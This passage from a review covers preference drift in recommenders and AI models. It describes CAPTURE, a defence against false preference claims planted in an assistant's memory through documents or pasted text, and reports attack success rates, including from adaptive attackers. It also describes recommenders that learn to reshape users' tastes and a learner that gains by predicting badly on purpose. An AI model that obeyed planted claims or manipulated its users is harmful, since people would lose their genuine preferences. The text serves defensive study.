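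The limit doesn't apply to rules that use more information. Using the full history never does worse against a given attacker, and does better under a stated condition. Asking the user can help even when the history doesn't. If genuine and planted claims are equally common and d = 0.2, the best simple rule is wrong 40% of the time. A question that gets a wrong answer 5% of the time is then worthwhile if its burden on the user is less than 0.35 times the harm of one error.

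CAPTURE puts these ideas into practice. It keeps lasting values, preferences tied to a context, and passing goals in separate layers that fade at different rates. When a new claim arrives, it can keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular context, replace it, hold the claim back until other evidence supports it, or ask. The researchers tuned it to ask at most once in 12 interactions. They tested it on 480 invented conversations:

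| Method | Genuine changes followed | Success of planted claims | Success when the attacker adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent statements | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Accept only what comes from the user | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

The filter in the second row does well against claims hidden in documents, but when the user pastes an attacker's text into the chat, 43.6% of attacks succeed against it, compared with 17.5% against CAPTURE. If the attacker has CAPTURE's published weights, CAPTURE is no more secure than the filter, though it still follows more genuine changes. Most of CAPTURE's improvement over simpler methods comes from training on labelled examples, since the Transformer, a standard neural network, performs almost as well when trained on the same labels.

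The researchers also replayed conversations that 40 people had held with an assistant over two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its lead in answer quality. But the researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and whenever the system asked a question, the replay supplied the correct answer from the participant's notes. Real users may answer carelessly, so the replay can't show how well asking users questions works in practice.

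### Checks from outside the company

Outside auditors can't create a holdout group on someone else's platform, but they can set up test accounts that follow a fixed script, such as watching every dumpling video and skipping everything else. They then record what each account is shown every month. If an account's slate fills with short comedy clips, its user's tastes can't have changed, so the platform's algorithm, its stock of videos or the behaviour of other users must have. Running several identical accounts shows how much slates vary by chance. To audit a pricing agent, an auditor can request prices for the same product at the same moment from accounts with different histories.

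Test accounts can't show how people respond, and the scripts that run them may not behave like real viewers. Browser extensions avoid both problems by changing or recording what volunteers see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used an extension to run an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users, without relying on the platform. Hiding 82% of the ads increased the time people spent on the site by only 6%. Replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones reduced clicks on ads and, in the long run, engagement. An extension can rearrange or hide what the platform sends, but it can't retrain the platform's model, and volunteers who install one may not be typical users.

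### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places the broadest duties on platforms. These duties apply to services the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and must consider the design of recommender systems. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Article 40 lets regulators demand an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work and how it tests them, and lets approved researchers obtain data to study systemic risks.

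Article 27 also requires platforms to disclose the main criteria their recommenders use, and Article 38 requires the very large ones to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. Researchers can compare that feed with the default, but users choose whether to use it, so the comparison isn't randomised. None of these articles mentions preference drift or requires a holdout group. The United States has no general federal law that imposes similar duties on recommenders.

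The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in November 2025, requires many sellers to state beside a price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Because both laws cover only personalised prices, they don't apply to an agent that learns from total sales and charges everyone the same, even if its discounts steadily change what customers regard as a normal price.

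## Correcting drift and limiting influence

The right correction depends on what has drifted. If Ruth has taken up running, her recommender needs newer data about her. If months of recommended comedy clips have changed her tastes, newer data would only help the recommender serve the tastes it created. If retraining has filled her homepage with short clips, the company has to correct the recommender, whatever Ruth now wants.

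| Remedy | Where it acts | Drift it suits | Best test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise predicted changes in users | Objective | Induced preference change | Simulated users |
| Remove the reward for changing users | Learning process | Induced preference change | Simulated users |
| Keep users' choices varied | What the system shows | Induced preference change | Mathematical proof |
| Rank by survey answers or content | What the system shows | System drift, inaccurate user models | Field experiments |
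| User controls and resets | Operation | Stale user models | Users' ratings of feeds |
| Retraining | Operation | Stale user models | Routine use |
| Rollback | Operation | System drift | GPT-4o |
| Limits on price changes | Operation | System drift in pricing agents | Worked examples |

### Penalising predicted changes in users

In their 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose scoring a recommender on how it changes its users as well as on engagement. A company would follow four steps before deploying a new policy:

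1. **Learn how preferences change.** The company's logs contain slates and choices but no preferences. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates what she now wants. An assumed *choice model* turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logs.
2. **Simulate the new policy.** The policy offers a slate, the network and the choice model produce a pick, and the pick joins the history. Many repetitions show where the policy would take users' preferences.
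3. **Compare the result with "safe shifts".** These are paths of preference that the designers trust. Carroll and colleagues use two: no change at all, and the change under a random recommender, their stand-in for natural preference change.
4. **Penalise the difference** when training the policy.

They describe preferences by a vector u and each item by a vector x, so that the item's value to the user is u·x. If she picks item x_t at step t, the distance from a safe path is the sum over all steps of

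x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(safe)

This measures how much more her picks please her than they would have done if her preferences had followed the safe path. Subtracting a third of each distance from engagement leaves a third of

x_t·u_t + x_t·u_0 + x_t·u_t(random)

where u_0 is her starting preferences. The penalised recommender therefore does best with items that suit three versions of the user. Suppose a comedy clip is worth 8 to the comedy fan Ruth could become, 1 to Ruth as she started and 2 to Ruth after a spell of random videos. It scores 11. A cooking video worth 5 to all three scores 15.

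The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences followed the theory of chosen worldviews described earlier. The table gives average totals over ten-step sessions. (Rounding explains small differences in the sums.)

| Measure | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
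| Value by preferences under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users' preferences in one narrow region. Judged by users' starting preferences, the items they picked had slightly negative value. The penalty raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05, but some gain was expected because the researchers trained the penalised recommender to maximise that sum. The 30% fall in engagement is more informative, and few companies would accept it without another reason to do so.

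These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would want to train on its learned model instead, to avoid experimenting on people. When the researchers trained the recommenders this way, the penalised one scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, judged by users' true preferences. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, at 7.17, but still ranked the two correctly.

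Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues built their simulation so that some preferences made users more predictable, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users towards them. The method also needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can check that model directly against users' preferences. The estimates were still fairly accurate when the researchers deliberately used a wrong choice model. The wrong model predicted choices less accurately, which a company could detect. But the researchers tested only one such error.

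The random recommender is a questionable baseline for natural change. For Carroll and colleagues, the ideal baseline would be how a person's preferences would develop if she could see and absorb everything on offer. Random slates are not chosen to steer users, but they still influence them. In the simulation, users who received random slates drifted in the opposite direction from those who received the trained recommenders' slates. Penalizing departures from this baseline also discourages changes a user would welcome, such as an interest in running that random videos would never have started.

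### Removing the reward for changing users

Penalties require designers to specify which changes they trust. Krueger and colleagues instead tried to keep a learner from benefiting from any change it causes. In their prediction test, population-based training spread a strategy of predicting badly in one round to make the next round easier. Their remedy, *context swapping*, gives the easier round to a different learner.

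Suppose 20 learners each work in a separate copy of the environment and move to the next copy after every step. If the training procedure compares learners every ten steps, none returns to an earlier copy before the comparison. A learner that predicts badly then scores worse than the others, because the benefit of its bad prediction goes to the next learner to enter that copy. The procedure therefore stops copying the bad predictor.

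Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its normal level in both the prediction test and the prisoner's dilemma. The exceptions were small populations that the procedure compared very often. Ten learners compared after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method also didn't work well on the simulated news site.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the news simulation and found a likely reason why swapping learners between groups of users increased drift. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests changed less. Later, experience with many groups made the learners more accurate. An accurate recommender shows each user the same topics more often, and in this simulation users become more interested in a topic each time they see it, so the drift ended up larger. On a real platform, it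 would also be hard to find similar groups of users who don't influence one another.

Farquhar and colleagues leave the learners in place and change the training objective. They call part of the world, such as users' preferences, *delicate* if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could do harm by deliberately changing it.

A *path-specific objective* scores recommendations without counting the indirect effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans described, in which recommendations change users' preferences and therefore their later clicks. It evaluates each recommendation as though the user's preferences had developed along a default path, so the system is still rewarded for good recommendations but gets no extra reward for changing preferences.

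Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. A path-specific objective scores the short way as though the person were still blocking it, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way. A recommender trained like this could respond to Ruth's new interest in running without having had a reason to create it.

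Designers can choose the default path by simulating a policy they trust, by assuming a rule for how preferences develop, or by holding preferences constant. On the simulated news site, all three methods slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, without meaningful loss of accuracy. They added less than 15% to training time.

The users' interests still changed a good deal. Even a random recommender caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more. Removing a system's incentive to influence users makes it safe only if its accidental effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability* and know no general way to prove it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. But a recommender with no incentive to radicalise a user will still do so if the articles she finds most interesting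 also happen to radicalise her.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty also covers accidental changes. A user whose tastes have changed tends to pick items that score badly by her old tastes, so the recommender has an incentive to keep her tastes as they were. This is useful if she is drifting towards gambling, but harmful if she is learning to like opera. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a system with no incentive to change or preserve users' preferences, because they don't want it to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence.

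Both approaches depend on a model of how users change. Experiments alone generally can't identify path-specific effects over more than one step, because that would require observing the same user with and without the change. Shortening the optimisation horizon doesn't avoid the need for such a model either, since a myopic system can still gain from clickbait.

### Keeping choices varied

A company can also limit what a system shows, without changing how it learns. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study what a recommender should offer a user like the one in their model of habit, but with a memory in which all past choices count equally. She picks items in proportion to her scores for them, and the recommender doesn't know how her past choices affect those scores. It has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the *entropy*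 of her choices above a minimum:

H = −Σ vᵢ log vᵢ

where vᵢ is the share of her choices that went to item i. With two items, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33.

The recommender doesn't control what Ruth picks, but it can often steer her picks by choosing what goes on each menu. Suppose each menu shows two items and Ruth's scores are 0.6 for comedy, 0.3 for cooking and 0.3 for running. If comedy appears on half the menus and each of the others on three quarters, she picks all three equally often. However, the recommender can't get her to pick running more often than she would if it were on every menu.

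The algorithm begins by offering menus that keep the user's history close to an even mix, and learns from small variations how her scores respond. It then uses this to choose menus that earn more reward. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds.

That regret is measured against a modest benchmark, the best mix of choices that the recommender could bring about whatever the user's history. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss against the best fixed mix of menus shrinks to zero, because matching that mix may require an early commitment that the recommender can't reverse. If Ruth has picked 1,000 comedy clips and nothing else, she needs 1,000 other choices to bring comedy down to half her history. A recommender that avoids such "rabbit holes" can still bring about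 other mixes. If users are always willing enough to try every item, the benchmark also includes a close match to every sufficiently varied mix. Diversity can therefore help the platform as well as the user.

Agarwal and Brown later extended the results to users whose older choices count for less, which makes them easier to redirect. At the rate in the earlier habit example, four choices of something else reduce Ruth's comedy share from 100% to 41%. When liking grows roughly in proportion to familiarity, and memory is long but not unlimited, a new algorithm can compete with almost any mix of choices, including narrow ones. This weakens the argument that diversity is good for business, and it means a platform could steer such users almost anywhere.

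All these results are theorems about idealised users. They limit how concentrated choices become but do not stop tastes from changing. Adding new videos is no substitute unless the algorithm shows them to users, as it does in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues.

### Ranking by signals other than engagement

Platforms have tested ranking changes on far more people than the methods above were tested on. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learns from a one-question survey asking users how well the video they just watched matches their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules, compared with 63.2% of those identified by the new model. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with a low one move down.

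In a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports similar results on a social media platform, where a survey-based signal increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Surveys can therefore correct an inaccurate picture of the user without hurting the business. But Meta still judges the change partly by engagement and retention, so its results don't show what a company would do if people valued a feed they used less.

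That conflict may be common. When Kim and colleagues let young adults curate their own news feeds, their feeds differed from an engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did. Milli and colleagues built timelines from the tweets each Twitter user said they valued most. These contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based timelines, but may have reinforced users' existing views. The curated feeds in Kim's study contained about as much content from the other political side as the engagement-maximising feed did, so this doesn't always happen.

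Other rankers judge the content itself. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five such rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Some rankers promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or that both parties' supporters would probably find valuable. One added news from credible sources. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group.

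| Outcome | Average effect of the five rankers |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards the two parties, out of 100 | −1.5 points |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Quality of users' experiences | −0.038 standard deviations |

The fall in polarisation is tiny, but at 1.5 points it equals about two and a half years of the recent US increase. The researchers expect the effect to last as long as the ranking stays in place, since users typically take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm and the experiment ran for six. The extension didn't work on phones, so a platform-wide change might have a larger effect. Users' experiences worsened mainly because of two rankers, one that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

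A smaller test on Bluesky found no such drawback. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The third feed demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* estimates that this feed contained 6% to 7% less moralised, emotional content about rival groups than the engagement-based feed. After the election, the third feed's users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the feeds barely changed how people posted, liked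 or shared.

These rankers are a remedy for system drift if a platform's designers wanted constructive debate and got outrage. But they are also meant to influence users. Stray and colleagues set out to change how people feel about their opponents, and they acknowledge that this raises ethical and political questions.

### User controls and resets

Users can sometimes tell that a recommender has misread them, and a control lets them correct it. Without one, their objections can make the problem worse. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes evidence that X's algorithm learns strongly from replies, although they made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study. People who replied to posts that clashed with their values tended to get more of those posts.

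Facebook has a "Not Interested" button for short videos, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Social Media Today reports that a related control, "Show Less", lowers a video's ranking score only temporarily. A temporary effect suits a passing mood but is less useful to someone who has stopped drinking and never wants to see cocktail recipes again.

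Buttons also limit what people can say about their preferences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested a system that interviews people about what they want to see and builds a feed from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed to the baseline in 48% of cases and the baseline in 29%, with no preference in the rest. When people filled in a structured form instead, 33% preferred the result and 28% the baseline, which is no clear improvement. People may therefore need help to say what they want.

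A reset erases the whole record. This is the fastest way to correct a stale user model, but it discards whatever was still accurate. In the earlier example of averaging Ruth's last 17 ratings, a reset would more than triple the typical error at first, and after five new ratings the error would still be about 50% larger than before the reset. A reset therefore helps someone who has just become vegetarian more than someone whose tastes have shifted slightly.

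A reset also cannot restore the user's earlier tastes. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X users to a chronological feed, the users still followed the accounts they had added under the algorithmic feed. A full reset would have to let people review those accounts too. Controls for AI assistants should delete a memory rather than mark it as retracted, because the assistants in Lu's test often ignored such marks.

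### Retraining and rollback

Frequent retraining keeps a user model current, but it can also speed up the feedback loop. Suppose Ruth opens 24% of the comedy clips and 20% of the cooking videos she sees, and her tastes never change. Each time the recommender retrains, it divides her slate between the two in proportion to her clicks since the previous retraining. If the shares start equal, the ratio of comedy to cooking grows by a factor of 1.2 with each retraining. If the company retrains every three months, comedy fills 67% of the slate after a year. If it retrains every month, comedy fills 90%.

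The recommender makes this error because it counts clicks without adjusting for how often it showed each kind of video. If it used click rates instead, comedy would stay at 55% on any schedule. But this correction works only because Ruth's tastes are fixed. If each showing also makes her like comedy more, her click rate rises too, and frequent retraining responds to that rise sooner. A schedule that suits a user whose interests change on their own can therefore be too fast for one whose interests follow the feed. Companies could slow the loop without ignoring new interests by reserving a few random places in each slate and giving more weight to the responses they get.

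Another option is to clean the training data, but in language models trained on user feedback, this sometimes replaced one harmful behaviour with a subtler one.

If retraining has gone wrong, the company can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Rollback works well for system drift if the company has kept the old version and knows when the trouble began. It works less well for recommenders, because the restored version still bases its recommendations on users' recent histories. If Ruth's last six months of history are mostly comedy, the old recommender will keep offering her comedy.

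The company could also restore the old histories to correct the system drift, but this would make the user models stale by erasing every real change since then, including Ruth's interest in running. A compromise is to keep the recent data but give less weight to choices that users made from the faulty version's slates. Searches deserve more weight, since Ruth typed "marathon training" without first seeing it recommended.

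### Limits on price changes

Pricing agents can change a price in seconds, so an obvious safeguard is to limit how far the price may move in each period. The limit gives staff time to step in and protects customers from sudden increases, but it doesn't correct an agent that is moving towards the wrong price.

The earlier agent maximises each period's revenue while customers' reference price moves halfway to each new price. If the price and the reference price both start at £25, revenue starts at £1,250 per period. Without a limit, the agent cuts the price to £18.75 at once, and revenue falls below £1,250 in the third period. If price changes are limited to £1 per period, revenue doesn't fall below £1,250 until the seventh period. The price still ends up at £16.67 in both cases. The limit slows the damage but also delays its first sign in the revenue figures.

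A price floor would stop the decline if the seller knew where to set it. A seller who doesn't know can keep charging a holdout group the old price, and can then detect the damage earlier than from revenue figures.

Limits may do more harm where several agents compete. In Lee's market, a seller could gain by cutting its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stayed high. If the rules allowed a cut of only 0.05 per period, rivals would have time to respond before the seller gained much, so high prices might be easier to sustain. Such a limit would counteract remedies that make undercutting harder to detect. Limiting only price increases would leave sellers free to undercut, but they might hesitate to cut a price they couldn't quickly raise again.
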